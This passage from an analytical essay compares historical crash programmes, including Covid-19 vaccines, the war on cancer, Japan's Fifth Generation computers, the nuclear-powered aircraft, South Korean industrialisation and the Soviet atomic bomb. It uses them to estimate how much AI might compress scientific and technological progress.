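| Work began | 13 January | 27 January |
| First human dose | 16 March | 23 April |
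| Large trial began | 27 July | 27 July |
| Main result | 30 November | 18 November |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |

Moderna's scientists started work on a Monday morning, two days after the genome was published. They and their NIH colleagues finalised the vaccine's sequence that day, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The next table divides the 342 days from genome to authorisation into stages, using shipping dates from Moderna (2020).

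| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Designing it | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first batch | 42 | 12% |
| Preparing the first trial | 21 | 6% |
| Early trials in people | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, up to the main result | 126 | 37% |
| Final review and authorisation | 18 | 5% |

Trials in people took three-quarters of the time. Apart from the first batch, manufacturing added no time, because Moderna built up production during the trials.

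If an AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, authorisation would have come two days sooner. Even if it had removed all 65 days before the first human dose, the compression factor would have been only 1.2. BioNTech's experience suggests the gain might have been smaller. BioNTech gave its first dose 38 days after Moderna, but the two companies' large trials began on the same day and BioNTech's vaccine was authorised a week before Moderna's.

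### Comparison with earlier vaccines

The previous fastest vaccine to develop, for mumps, took about four years. In 1963 Maurice Hilleman, a scientist at the drug company Merck, took virus samples from his sick five-year-old daughter, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the resulting vaccine in 1967. The Covid-19 vaccines have a compression factor of 4.3 relative to the mumps vaccine.

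Developing a vaccine takes five to ten years on average, most of it spent on clinical trials, according to *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives a figure of about ten years or more in *Vaccine Development*. Compared with ten years, the Covid-19 vaccines would represent a speed-up of almost 11 times.

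These comparisons overstate how much faster the Covid-19 vaccines were developed, because they use the date of emergency authorisation, whereas the mumps vaccine had full approval in 1967. An emergency authorisation is temporary, and the FDA grants it on less evidence. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received full approval in August 2021, 19 months after the genome's publication. That is about 2.5 times as fast as the mumps vaccine and 6 times as fast as a ten-year norm.

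The coronavirus was also an easy target, and money and urgency alone would not have produced a vaccine against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in eleven months. In 1984 the US health secretary predicted an HIV vaccine within two years. By the time of the pandemic, governments and donors had spent roughly $20 billion on the search, and all of the 200 or so candidates had failed. A coat of sugar shields HIV's proteins, and the virus attacks the cells that direct the immune response. The coronavirus had an obvious weak point in its spike, and by the end of 2020 at least ten vaccines against it had some form of authorisation somewhere in the world, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

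### The groundwork for a two-day design

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because scientists had already solved three difficult problems.

The first obstacle to mRNA vaccines was that the body treats injected mRNA as an invader and destroys it before cells can read it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that modifying some of the building blocks of synthetic RNA made it safe to inject. As with penicillin, neglect caused some of the delay. Karikó had worked on RNA through the 1990s with little success winning grants, and the university had demoted her.

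The mRNA also needed protection on its way into the cell. Pieter Cullis and his team at the University of British Columbia had studied lipids, or fats, since the 1980s. *The long road to mRNA vaccines*, from Canada's health research agency, CIHR, dates their work on lipid particles for medicine to 1995. The particles form a tiny bubble around the genetic material and carry it into cells. In the 2010s the team began working with Karikó and Weissman on vaccines.

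The third problem was the spike, which changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. Only the earlier shape prompts a useful immune response. NIH researchers learned this from the related virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and found that they could lock the spike in the right shape by altering its genetic code. For the Covid-19 vaccine, this meant changing two of the spike's amino acids, at positions 986 and 987, as *mRNA vaccines* describes. In January 2020 the NIH team applied the method to the new virus and had the correct form ready for experiments within days.

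Moderna had been preparing too. It had raised over $5 billion in ten years, worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and started building its factory in 2016. In the two years before the pandemic, it made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials. According to Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, the company and the NIH began work on the new virus as a dry run to find out how long they would need in a real emergency.

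The compression factor in the table falls when the count starts earlier. The table assumes that, without the emergency, the vaccine would have arrived either four or ten years after the genome was published.

| Counting from | Years to authorisation | Factor if otherwise 4 years | Factor if otherwise 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the genome, January 2020 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| Moderna's first coronavirus work, 2015 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
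| RNA made safe to inject, 2005 | 15.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lipid particles for medicine, 1995 | 25.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The top row shows how quickly companies could apply a method that was already ready. The lower rows are a better guide to Amodei's forecast because they include some of the groundwork. They leave open whether AI could have sped up that earlier work. A large increase in research effort might remove delays like Karikó's trouble finding money.

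Some of the groundwork came from the failed search for an HIV vaccine. Through that search, researchers had developed tools for measuring immune responses and networks for running trials quickly, and they began using both for Covid-19 within days. The search also produced most of the technology for another type of Covid-19 vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein.

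### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme run by its health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) puts the money committed by the end of 2020 at about $13 billion, less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project adjusted for inflation.

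Like the bomb project, Warp Speed used parallel approaches. It backed six vaccines of three types, two of each:

| Type | How it works | Position in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA (Moderna, Pfizer-BioNTech) | Cells receive mRNA instructions for the spike | Both authorised |
| Viral vector (Janssen, AstraZeneca) | A harmless virus carries the gene for the spike into cells | Both in large trials |
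| Protein (Novavax, Sanofi/GSK) | The injection contains the spike protein itself | Novavax in a large trial, Sanofi/GSK still in early trials |

Only the protein type had a long record in licensed vaccines. If officials had backed only that type, they would have had no authorised vaccine that January.

The programme also paid companies to start large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Moderna's agreements with the government provided up to $955 million for trials and expanding production. BioPharm International (2020) reported that Pfizer had announced in early May it would risk its own money in the same way.

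Companies could overlap stages like this in normal times, but they rarely want to. Two companies told GAO that they usually work in sequence partly to limit their losses, because each stage is expensive and helps them judge whether the next is worth paying for. The government greatly reduced the money they would lose if a vaccine failed.

Early production still did not deliver enough vaccine. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. Suppliers took 4 to 12 weeks to send items that had previously shipped within a week, and few factories could fill and seal vials. In early February, Pfizer was making 4 to 5 million doses available each week and expected to pass 13 million by mid-March. The company credited larger batches, higher yields and faster laboratory tests, among other changes (Young, 2021, *Written Testimony of John Young*). Manufacturers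 were improving the process while expanding production, as with wartime penicillin.

### What companies skipped and what they overlapped

The companies skipped few development steps. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose the dose most likely to work, even though that dose might be higher than necessary. Some companies did not repeat every animal safety test for the new vaccine. One already had more than ten animal safety studies of other vaccines made with the same technology, none of which had raised safety concerns.

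Some safety evidence also came later than usual. The FDA normally expects at least six months of safety data after the last injection before it licenses a vaccine. For emergency authorisation it accepted a median of two months, so half the volunteers had been followed for at least that long. Most side effects appear within six weeks, and the companies kept monitoring volunteers after authorisation. The trials were unusually large. According to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*, companies submitted more data on effectiveness than is typical for a new vaccine.

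Companies saved time mostly by overlapping steps. At least half of them began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. Vaccine trials normally have three phases, which test safety in a small group, then the immune response in a larger one, and finally protection in thousands of people. Every company that had reached the third phase by January 2021 started it before completing the first.

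Companies also shortened the pauses between trial phases. One said it would normally take six months to review second-phase results before starting the third phase, but it took three weeks for its Covid-19 vaccine. That saved more than five months, over 80 times as much time as Moderna would have saved by designing its vaccine instantly.

### Waiting for infections and side effects

In a large vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. They then wait for people to catch the disease in everyday life. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,661 volunteers and based their final analysis on just 170 infections, Pfizer (2020) reported. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's efficacy is the share of infections it prevented:

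1 − (8 ÷ 162) = 95%

The trial had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus, and better analysis could not make that happen sooner. Infections accumulate faster when a trial enrolls more people or the epidemic worsens. When BioNTech (2020) announced the first results on 9 November, the trial had recorded 94 infections. It reached 170 by the final analysis nine days later, while infection rates were setting records. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, the companies would have needed roughly twice as many volunteers or twice as long.

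The requirement for two months of safety data set another limit. Volunteers received their doses three weeks apart, so even if everyone had joined on the first day, 27 July, the companies could not have met the requirement before 17 October. Because people joined gradually, the companies met it in mid-November, after the first efficacy result. Their application therefore had to wait longer for the safety data than for enough infections to measure efficacy.

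Better knowledge of biology could shorten vaccine trials. If immunologists knew which changes in the blood reliably show that a vaccine protects people, they could look for them within weeks instead of waiting for infections. But they would first need to compare people who became infected with people who did not to find such a marker, so the first vaccine against an unfamiliar disease would benefit least.

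### Challenge trials

During 2020 some scientists and ethicists proposed a more direct shortcut, the challenge trial, in which researchers would vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose. Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine this way in 1796, when he gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox. In 2020 companies ran challenge studies on mice, hamsters and monkeys, but animal results only imperfectly predict how a vaccine will work in people.

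A challenge trial needs very few volunteers. If exposure infects half of unvaccinated people and the vaccine is 95% effective, researchers with 50 volunteers in each group would expect about 25 infections among the unvaccinated and one or two among the vaccinated. They could have the answer within weeks of the last injection. Supporters argued that young, healthy adults faced a low risk and were entitled to accept it for the sake of others. The benefit could have been large, since the recorded death toll rose by about 12,000 a day between early December 2020 and early February 2021.

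Opponents pointed out that doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that a death could have damaged trust in vaccines generally. Results from young volunteers are also little guide to how well a vaccine protects old people, who were in most danger. A hundred people are far too few to detect uncommon side effects. Severe allergic reactions to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine occurred about 11 times per million doses, too rarely to measure even in the 43,000-person trial.

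A challenge trial alone would probably not have saved Pfizer and BioNTech any time, because they had evidence that the vaccine worked before they had enough safety data to apply for authorization. To gain time, they would also have had to start a large safety study earlier or persuade the FDA to accept less data. Manufacturing capacity would still have limited the benefit, since Pfizer expected to supply at most 50 million doses worldwide in 2020.

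Challenge trials would save more time for a disease that spreads slowly, because researchers might otherwise wait years for enough infections. British researchers ran the first one for Covid-19 in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. They infected a few dozen young adults to study the course of the disease, and none became seriously ill.

### Did later vaccines arrive as quickly?

After 2020, mRNA vaccines for other diseases took much longer. The FDA approved Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, in 2024. It approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, also from Moderna, on 5 August 2026, according to ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026). That was more than five and a half years after the company's Covid-19 vaccine, even though Moderna already had the factories, the lipid particles and safety data from very many people.

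This suggests that mRNA technology would not have produced the speed of 2020 without the crash programme. Flu vaccines already existed, so regulators had less reason to hurry and companies had less reason to risk overlapping the stages of development.

mRNA technology saves time in production. Manufacturers of traditional flu vaccines must start about six months before the season, when scientists can only predict which strains will circulate. Cameron (2026), in *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*, reports that Moderna needs two to three months, a compression factor of 2 to 3. In a trial, its vaccine was about 27% more effective than a standard flu shot. However, Pecci (2026) notes in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that the timing of strain selection could limit the benefit of faster production. If health authorities keep choosing strains early enough for the older methods,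 Moderna will gain little from being able to start later.

Politics has also slowed the technology. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million in funding for 22 mRNA vaccine projects. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has falsely called the mRNA Covid-19 shots the deadliest vaccines ever made. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, then reversed that decision a week later. When it approved the vaccine, it required another trial in people aged 65 and over.

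Experts interviewed for Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* did not see the approval as a sign that the government had changed its view. The cancelled projects included groundwork for future vaccines, so the cuts could slow the response to the next pandemic.

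## Crash programmes that missed their goals: cancer and Fifth Generation computers

Most of the crash programmes described so far reached their goals, although chemists could not make synthetic penicillin in time for the war. These programmes are a poor sample, because people who want a new crash programme tend to cite the ones that worked. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* quotes Wellerstein as saying that somebody calls for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week. Advocates of more energy research often cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The government's own energy research programmes of the 1970s would be a closer precedent, but Stine (2009) notes in *The Manhattan project, the Apollo program, and federal energy technology R&D programs* that most observers consider them less successful.

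Choosing examples by how they turned out leads to selection bias. If governments launch 20 crash programmes and 5 succeed, anyone who studies only those 5 will see a success rate of 100% instead of 25%. They may also misunderstand why the programmes succeeded. All 5 probably had plenty of money and urgency, but if the other 15 did too, money and urgency were not enough to guarantee success.

The three failures below are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often crash programmes fail, but they can help identify what the successful ones had besides money.

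### The promise of a cure by 1976

The American "war on cancer" was modelled on the space programme. In 1968 the physician Solomon Garb argued in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* that the country should set out to cure cancer as it had set out to put a man into orbit. He thought researchers should exploit the leads they already had instead of looking for new ones. Rettig (1977) describes in *Cancer Crusade* how Garb's book influenced Mary Lasker, a longtime lobbyist for medical research.

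In December 1969, five months after the Moon landing, Lasker's allies took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, said in it, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." He thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing.

One campaign paper, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, conceded that drugs brought only temporary relief from the cancers that killed the most people. But it argued that the country could expect to succeed because it had succeeded with atomic energy and space once it set a goal and funded the work.

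In the summer of 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously passed a resolution to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The government was then spending about $200 million a year on cancer research. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for another $100 million, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act.

Even at $300 million a year, cancer research would have taken 86 years to spend what Apollo cost. Senator Ralph Yarborough, one of the campaign's main supporters in Congress, wanted a billion dollars a year, because experts had once told him this would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. Supporters could therefore argue that cancer research never received funding on Apollo's scale. But more money probably wouldn't have produced a cure by 1976, because researchers didn't yet know what they had to build.

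### What researchers did not know in 1971

When Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, engineers could list most of what they needed and were already testing the main engine. Cancer researchers could not write such a list because they didn't know which genes and proteins made a normal cell cancerous. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* quotes Benno Schmidt, who chaired the panel that proposed the new cancer programme. "We didn't know what any of those things were," he recalled in 1995, referring to cancer and the other diseases that government scientists were studying. He thought basic research had to come before any hope of a cure.

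The goal was also much broader than a Moon landing. There are more than 100 types of cancer, and their biology proved far more complex than people imagined in 1971, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act*. A cure for one type may not work on another.

Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, is a good example of the missing groundwork. Five-year survival, adjusted for other causes of death, rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% among patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel, 2026) attributes the improvement to tyrosine kinase inhibitors, drugs that block a faulty enzyme that makes the cancer cells multiply. In 1971 nobody had identified this enzyme, so chemists could not have designed a drug to block it, however much money they had.

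Haste also did some harm. In 1972 the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society began a breast screening programme that would examine more than 270,000 women. Researchers had not yet fully assessed mammography, and many doctors lacked the training to interpret the results. In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021), the cancer specialist Otis Brawley writes that a pathologist reviewed 506 very small growths found by the programme and concluded that 66 were not cancer, even in its earliest form. Surgeons had already operated on almost all of those 66 women, usually removing the whole breast. The main risk of overlapping stages in the Manhattan Project was wasted money, but in the screening programme haste led to unnecessary surgery.

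People could have seen in 1971 that the deadline was unrealistic. Memorial Sloan Kettering notes that most medical scientists opposed the legislation, although many were mainly worried that it would draw attention away from other research. Nixon himself warned in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* that instant breakthroughs were rare and the wait might be long. But Rettig found that when Congress set the 1976 goal, nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called it preposterous. They all stood to gain from the promise and would not be held accountable if it failed.

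### Cancer deaths since 1971

The US cancer death rate was still rising in 1976 and did not peak until 1991, largely because so many people had smoked. By 2023 it had fallen 34% from that peak, which Siegel estimates prevented 4.8 million deaths. The rate fell by an average of about 1.3% a year, slower than the 2% in Amodei's cancer example. At 1.3% a year, a 95% reduction would take about 230 years instead of 150.

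Better treatment accounts for only part of this fall. Earlier diagnosis helped, and so did the decline in smoking, which didn't depend on understanding the biology of cancer cells. The death rate from lung cancer among men has fallen by 62% since 1990.

Survival figures look more impressive. The share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. But earlier diagnosis can raise this share without anyone living longer. A man who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a survivor if doctors found the tumour when he was 64, but not if they found it when he was 67. For this reason, Siegel considers death rates a better measure of progress.

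Treatment has also improved, and the gains have come faster recently. Siegel cites an estimate that better survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019, about four decades after the National Cancer Act.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The ministry called it the Fifth Generation because the previous four had run from vacuum tubes to microchips. A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project with engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54 billion yen, or $417 million, and the number of engineers at about 100. Hundreds more worked on the project at companies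 under contract.

The project bet on logic programming, in which programmers supply facts and rules instead of the usual step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given that Keiko is Hiro's mother, that Hiro is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Keiko is Yumi's grandparent.

ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes this kind of inference, applied to large stores of knowledge, as the core of future computing. A large store contains many rules to try, so ICOT planned parallel machines, in which many processors would work at once.

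ICOT's engineers did build such machines. In 1992 the institute's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* described its parallel system as the fastest symbol-processing machine. But Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure.

One reason was that ordinary processors kept getting faster. Their makers sold them in huge numbers and could afford to redesign them every few years, while ICOT was building small numbers of specialised machines. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they become 32 times faster over a ten-year project. A specialised machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in less than seven years. Customers could then run logic programs on an ordinary computer that also ran their other software.

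Artificial intelligence also moved away from logic programs, which need people to write down what they know. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a face or understanding a sentence, and neural networks, which learn from examples, later proved much better at such tasks.

The Fifth Generation project used parallel processors but pursued only one approach to artificial intelligence. ICOT chose logic programming at the outset, whereas the Manhattan Project had backed five ways of making bomb material. ICOT divided the work into three stages and planned each in detail only after seeing the results of the one before, but it kept logic programming at the centre throughout. The goal was also vague, since it was much harder to tell when a computer had mastered knowledge than whether astronauts had landed on the Moon.

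The project's leaders could have foreseen competition from ordinary processors, which had been improving rapidly for a decade. The weakness of logic programming was harder to foresee, because many leading researchers in 1982 expected artificial intelligence to come from written rules. That uncertainty was a good reason to fund a rival approach.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered bomber could in theory stay in the air for weeks without refuelling. The United States tried to develop one from 1946 to 1961 and spent $1.04 billion, more than half the cost of the Manhattan Project before adjusting for inflation. GAO reported in a 1963 audit that when the programme ended, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

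The main obstacle to a nuclear-powered aircraft was the weight of the shielding. A reactor gives off gamma rays and neutrons that would kill an unprotected crew. Dense materials such as lead stop gamma rays, while materials rich in hydrogen, such as paraffin wax, stop neutrons. *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (1957), a talk by NACA, the agency that became NASA, explains that the structure and payload of a large conventional aircraft make up about half its weight, leaving the other half for engines and fuel. A nuclear aircraft needs almost no fuel, so it can carry a reactor and shield instead. If these weigh more than the fuel they replace, the aircraft has to fly more slowly, and if they are too heavy, it can't take off.

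A shield between the reactor and the crew was not enough, because radiation also reached the crew by bouncing off the aircraft, the air and the ground. Engineers could save weight by moving some of the shielding from the reactor to a small crew compartment, but more radiation would then reach the rest of the aircraft, which could damage it and make it radioactive and hard to maintain. From 1955 to 1957 the Air Force flew a conventionally powered bomber with a test reactor on board. Its shielded crew compartment weighed 12 tons, according to Radiationworks.

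Unlike the Fifth Generation project, the programme used parallel approaches. General Electric heated the engine's air by passing it directly through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney planned to carry the heat to the engine in liquid metal. The liquid metal allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield, but it was corrosive, so the engine had to run at a lower temperature. Parallel approaches offer less protection when they all face the same obstacle.

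The programme also lacked Apollo's fixed goal. GAO found that officials repeatedly switched between research and an urgent effort to build a weapon. They spent $8 million on a hangar in Idaho that no nuclear aircraft ever used.

In 1948 a group at MIT predicted that nuclear-powered flight would take fifteen years and at least $1 billion to achieve, and that guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete by then, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024). President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme in March 1961, when it had cost about $1 billion and missiles had greatly improved.

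The 1948 group had also thought nuclear flight was probably possible, and in 1961 supporters were still promising a first flight in 1963. Their aircraft would have been slow and built mainly for show. Charles Wilson, a defence secretary in the 1950s, said even if everything had gone perfectly, "it still would have been a bum airplane". In an aircraft, the weight of the shield cancelled much of the advantage in energy per kilogram that had made the atomic bomb worth its cost.

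### Whether the programmes paid off in other ways

Defenders of all three programmes argue that the work produced valuable results even though it missed its goals. This is hard to check. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* explains that research has real wider benefits, but they are so spread out that tracing them to one programme may be impossible. It is also impossible to know what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere.

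The case is strongest for cancer. The National Cancer Act created a programme of cancer centres, expanded the national network for clinical trials and supported basic research, according to the National Cancer Institute. Frank Rauscher, who ran the institute from 1972 to 1976, thought one of the programme's most important legacies might be the discovery of oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, he also credited it with advances against other diseases, including AIDS. Rauscher was defending his own record, but the programme did help to build basic knowledge that its supporters had assumed already existed, and researchers needed this kind of knowledge before they could develop drugs like those for chronic myeloid leukaemia.

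In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) praised the Fifth Generation project for showing that engineers could use logic to design hardware and software together, and that parallel machines were enormously faster. ICOT was right that artificial intelligence would need parallel hardware. Today's systems run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, though the chips do arithmetic for neural networks rather than logical inference.

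The nuclear aircraft programme has the weakest defence. The Atomic Energy Commission, which helped to run it, told GAO that its research on shielding and heat-resistant materials was very valuable to the space effort, but that nobody could calculate how much time or money it had saved. Projects to build reactors for spacecraft did take on some of the programme's engineers and buildings in Idaho. But NASA put its plans to send people to Mars on hold, and Idaho National Laboratory says those projects had also shut down by the early 1970s.

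## Catching up: South Korean industry and the Soviet bomb

Countries that industrialised late are the clearest cases of whole economies making decades of progress in a few years. Britain took 58 years from 1780 to double its output per person, according to an estimate from the early 1980s, though later research suggests it took nearly 90. The United States took 47 years from 1839, and Japan took 34 from 1885. South Korea took 11 years from 1966 according to figures available in 1991, and nine according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea* (2025).

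South Korea did in nine years what took Britain about 6 times as long on the older estimate for Britain, and nearly 10 times as long on the newer one. The higher ratio is about the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade.

Other late starters grew quickly. Parente and Prescott (2003), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, looked at how long 56 countries took to raise income per person from about $2,000 to $4,000, in 1990 dollars. The median was 45 years for countries that reached $2,000 before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it later.

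But Parente and Prescott found that only countries that started out relatively poor had doubled their income in under a decade. No country near the top has quadrupled its income in 25 years, and the world's richest country has always taken at least 80 years to do so. A century of progress in a decade would require even faster growth at the frontier.

### How much of the growth was technology

Income can also grow quickly without rapid technical progress. *Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces estimates by Kim and Lau, who divided each country's growth between capital, labour and technical progress. South Korea's economy grew by 8.6% a year from 1960 to 1990. Capital, such as new factories and machines, accounted for 67% of this growth and technical progress for only 14%, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. In the United States, technical progress contributed about 1.5 points a year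 from 1948 to 1990.

Even during South Korea's economic miracle, its technology advanced at about the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for progress without AI, by roughly the measure they use. Japan advanced fastest of the nine economies compared, at about 3.1 points a year. Making a century of progress in a decade would require about 13 points a year.

These estimates probably understate how much Korean factories changed. When a company replaces an old machine with a better foreign one, much of the gain counts as capital, even though the machine brings new technology. But by buying the machine, the Korean company was catching up to a frontier that its inventors had already advanced.

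### Memory chips

South Korea's government set export targets in the 1960s and 1970s and steered cheap loans to companies that met them. From 1973 to 1979 it favoured heavy industry and chemicals. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) found that the targeted industries expanded, that companies buying their products benefited too, and that the gains outlasted the policy.

Samsung, one of South Korea's largest business groups, had made chips since 1974 and decided in February 1983 to compete in memory chips, which store a computer's data. It licensed its first design from the American company Micron for a few million dollars, according to *FAB*, an online history. It sent engineers to America for training and hired Koreans who had worked for American chip companies. The Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* reports that chip factories then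 usually took two to three years to build and that the Koreans cut this to six months, a compression factor of 4 to 6.

The table shows how Samsung closed the gap with American and Japanese companies. A 64K chip stores about 64,000 ones and zeros, and a 1M chip about a million. The figures come from *FAB* and a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009).

| Chip | Samsung's first version | Gap to the leaders |
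|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | about 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | 2 or 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 256M | 1994 | ahead |

Both sources are weak, and the gaps they report depend on which stage of development they compare. ETRI, South Korea's state electronics research institute, reports that American and Japanese companies had prototypes of the 4M chip in 1985, three years before Samsung did. Samsung's eventual lead is better documented. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) says Samsung became the world's largest memory maker in 1993.

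If the table is right, Samsung closed a four-year gap with the industry's leaders in about ten and a half years. Because the leaders kept advancing, it covered about fourteen and a half years of the industry's progress in that time, a compression factor of 1.4. This is much smaller than the factor for its factories, because a company catching up in a fast-moving industry has to match every new advance as well as the ones it missed.

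Shin argues that Japanese and Korean chipmakers shortened the stages of development without skipping any. They sometimes overlapped stages by working on two generations of chip at once. They overtook their rivals mainly by investing heavily in manufacturing, expanding production quickly and improving the process. In the 2000s, Japan's Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations of one kind of memory chip, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and sold more.

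Memory chips also suited a latecomer because they need more capital and less design work than other chips. Microprocessors, which do a computer's calculations, depend more on design, and Intel kept the lead in them for over four decades. Even after Samsung took the lead in memory, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that licensing, joint ventures and piracy of foreign technology remained central to growth in the region.

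### Slower growth near the frontier

South Korea's growth slowed as it approached the income of the richest countries. The table uses the World Bank's figures, adjusted for inflation.

| Decade | Growth in income per head, per year | Income per head at the end, in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 6.8% | $2,000 |
| 1970s | 7.5% | $4,100 |
| 1980s | 8.9% | $9,700 |
| 1990s | 6.3% | $17,800 |
| 2000s | 4.1% | $26,600 |
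| 2010s | 2.2% | $33,200 |

After the first doubling in 1975, income doubled again by 1984, 1993 and 2006. At the average pace of the ten years to 2024, the next doubling would come in about 2033, 27 years after the last.

The usual explanation is that South Korea was running out of existing technology to adopt. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited, Part 2* describes how a country that removes barriers to the leader's best practices grows rapidly while its capital and workforce adjust, then at about the leader's pace. Incomes in the leading countries have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, doubling roughly every 35 years. An ageing workforce and the 1997 financial crisis also held South Korea back, but income had passed its pre-crisis level by 1999 and growth kept slowing afterwards.

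### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. Like Samsung, the Soviet scientists copied something that already worked, but they got the design from spies.

Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, probably from its British agent John Cairncross, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who went to Los Alamos in 1944. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's research, credits him with key information about implosion. In September 1945 Fuchs also reported how fast the Americans were producing bomb material. A month later Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the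 plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

The spies therefore told Soviet scientists which methods worked and helped them avoid dead ends such as the plutonium gun. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb was possible. Stalin ordered a crash programme that month and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that he could have anything he asked for. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov followed the American route, working on both plutonium and enriched uranium.

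But Fuchs could not supply the many tons of uranium that a reactor needs to make plutonium. The Soviet Union had very little uranium at first. It took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while prospectors searched at home. They found deposits in Central Asia, where prisoners did the mining. According to Kirkus Reviews' description of Holloway's book on the project, hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in the uranium mines and elsewhere.

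The project also needed an entire industry. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* lists the first experimental reactor, the first plutonium production reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and facilities for making uranium metal. Kurchatov needed metallurgists and chemists to judge whether the stolen documents were right. The production reactor started up in June 1948, 14 months before the test.

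| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leader approves the full project | January 1942 | August 1945 |
| First reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Years from approval to test | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Years from first reactor to test | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The Soviet project took slightly longer than the American one, even though spies had told its scientists how the American bomb worked. The comparison understates how much this information helped, because the war had devastated the Soviet economy. If the project would have needed another two years without spies, which is only a guess, espionage compressed it by a factor of 1.5.

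The Soviet bomb project is the closest historical test of what happens when a government receives a working theory of the bomb. Having such a theory in 1938 would still have left the United States with roughly two and a half years of work. Kurchatov's team, working in a poorer country, needed nearly four years after the detailed plan arrived. Engineers who received a correct design for a new technology from an AI would be in a similar position if they had to build a new industry to make it. They could move much faster if suitable factories already existed, as Moderna's did in 2020.

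### Discoveries hidden in existing knowledge

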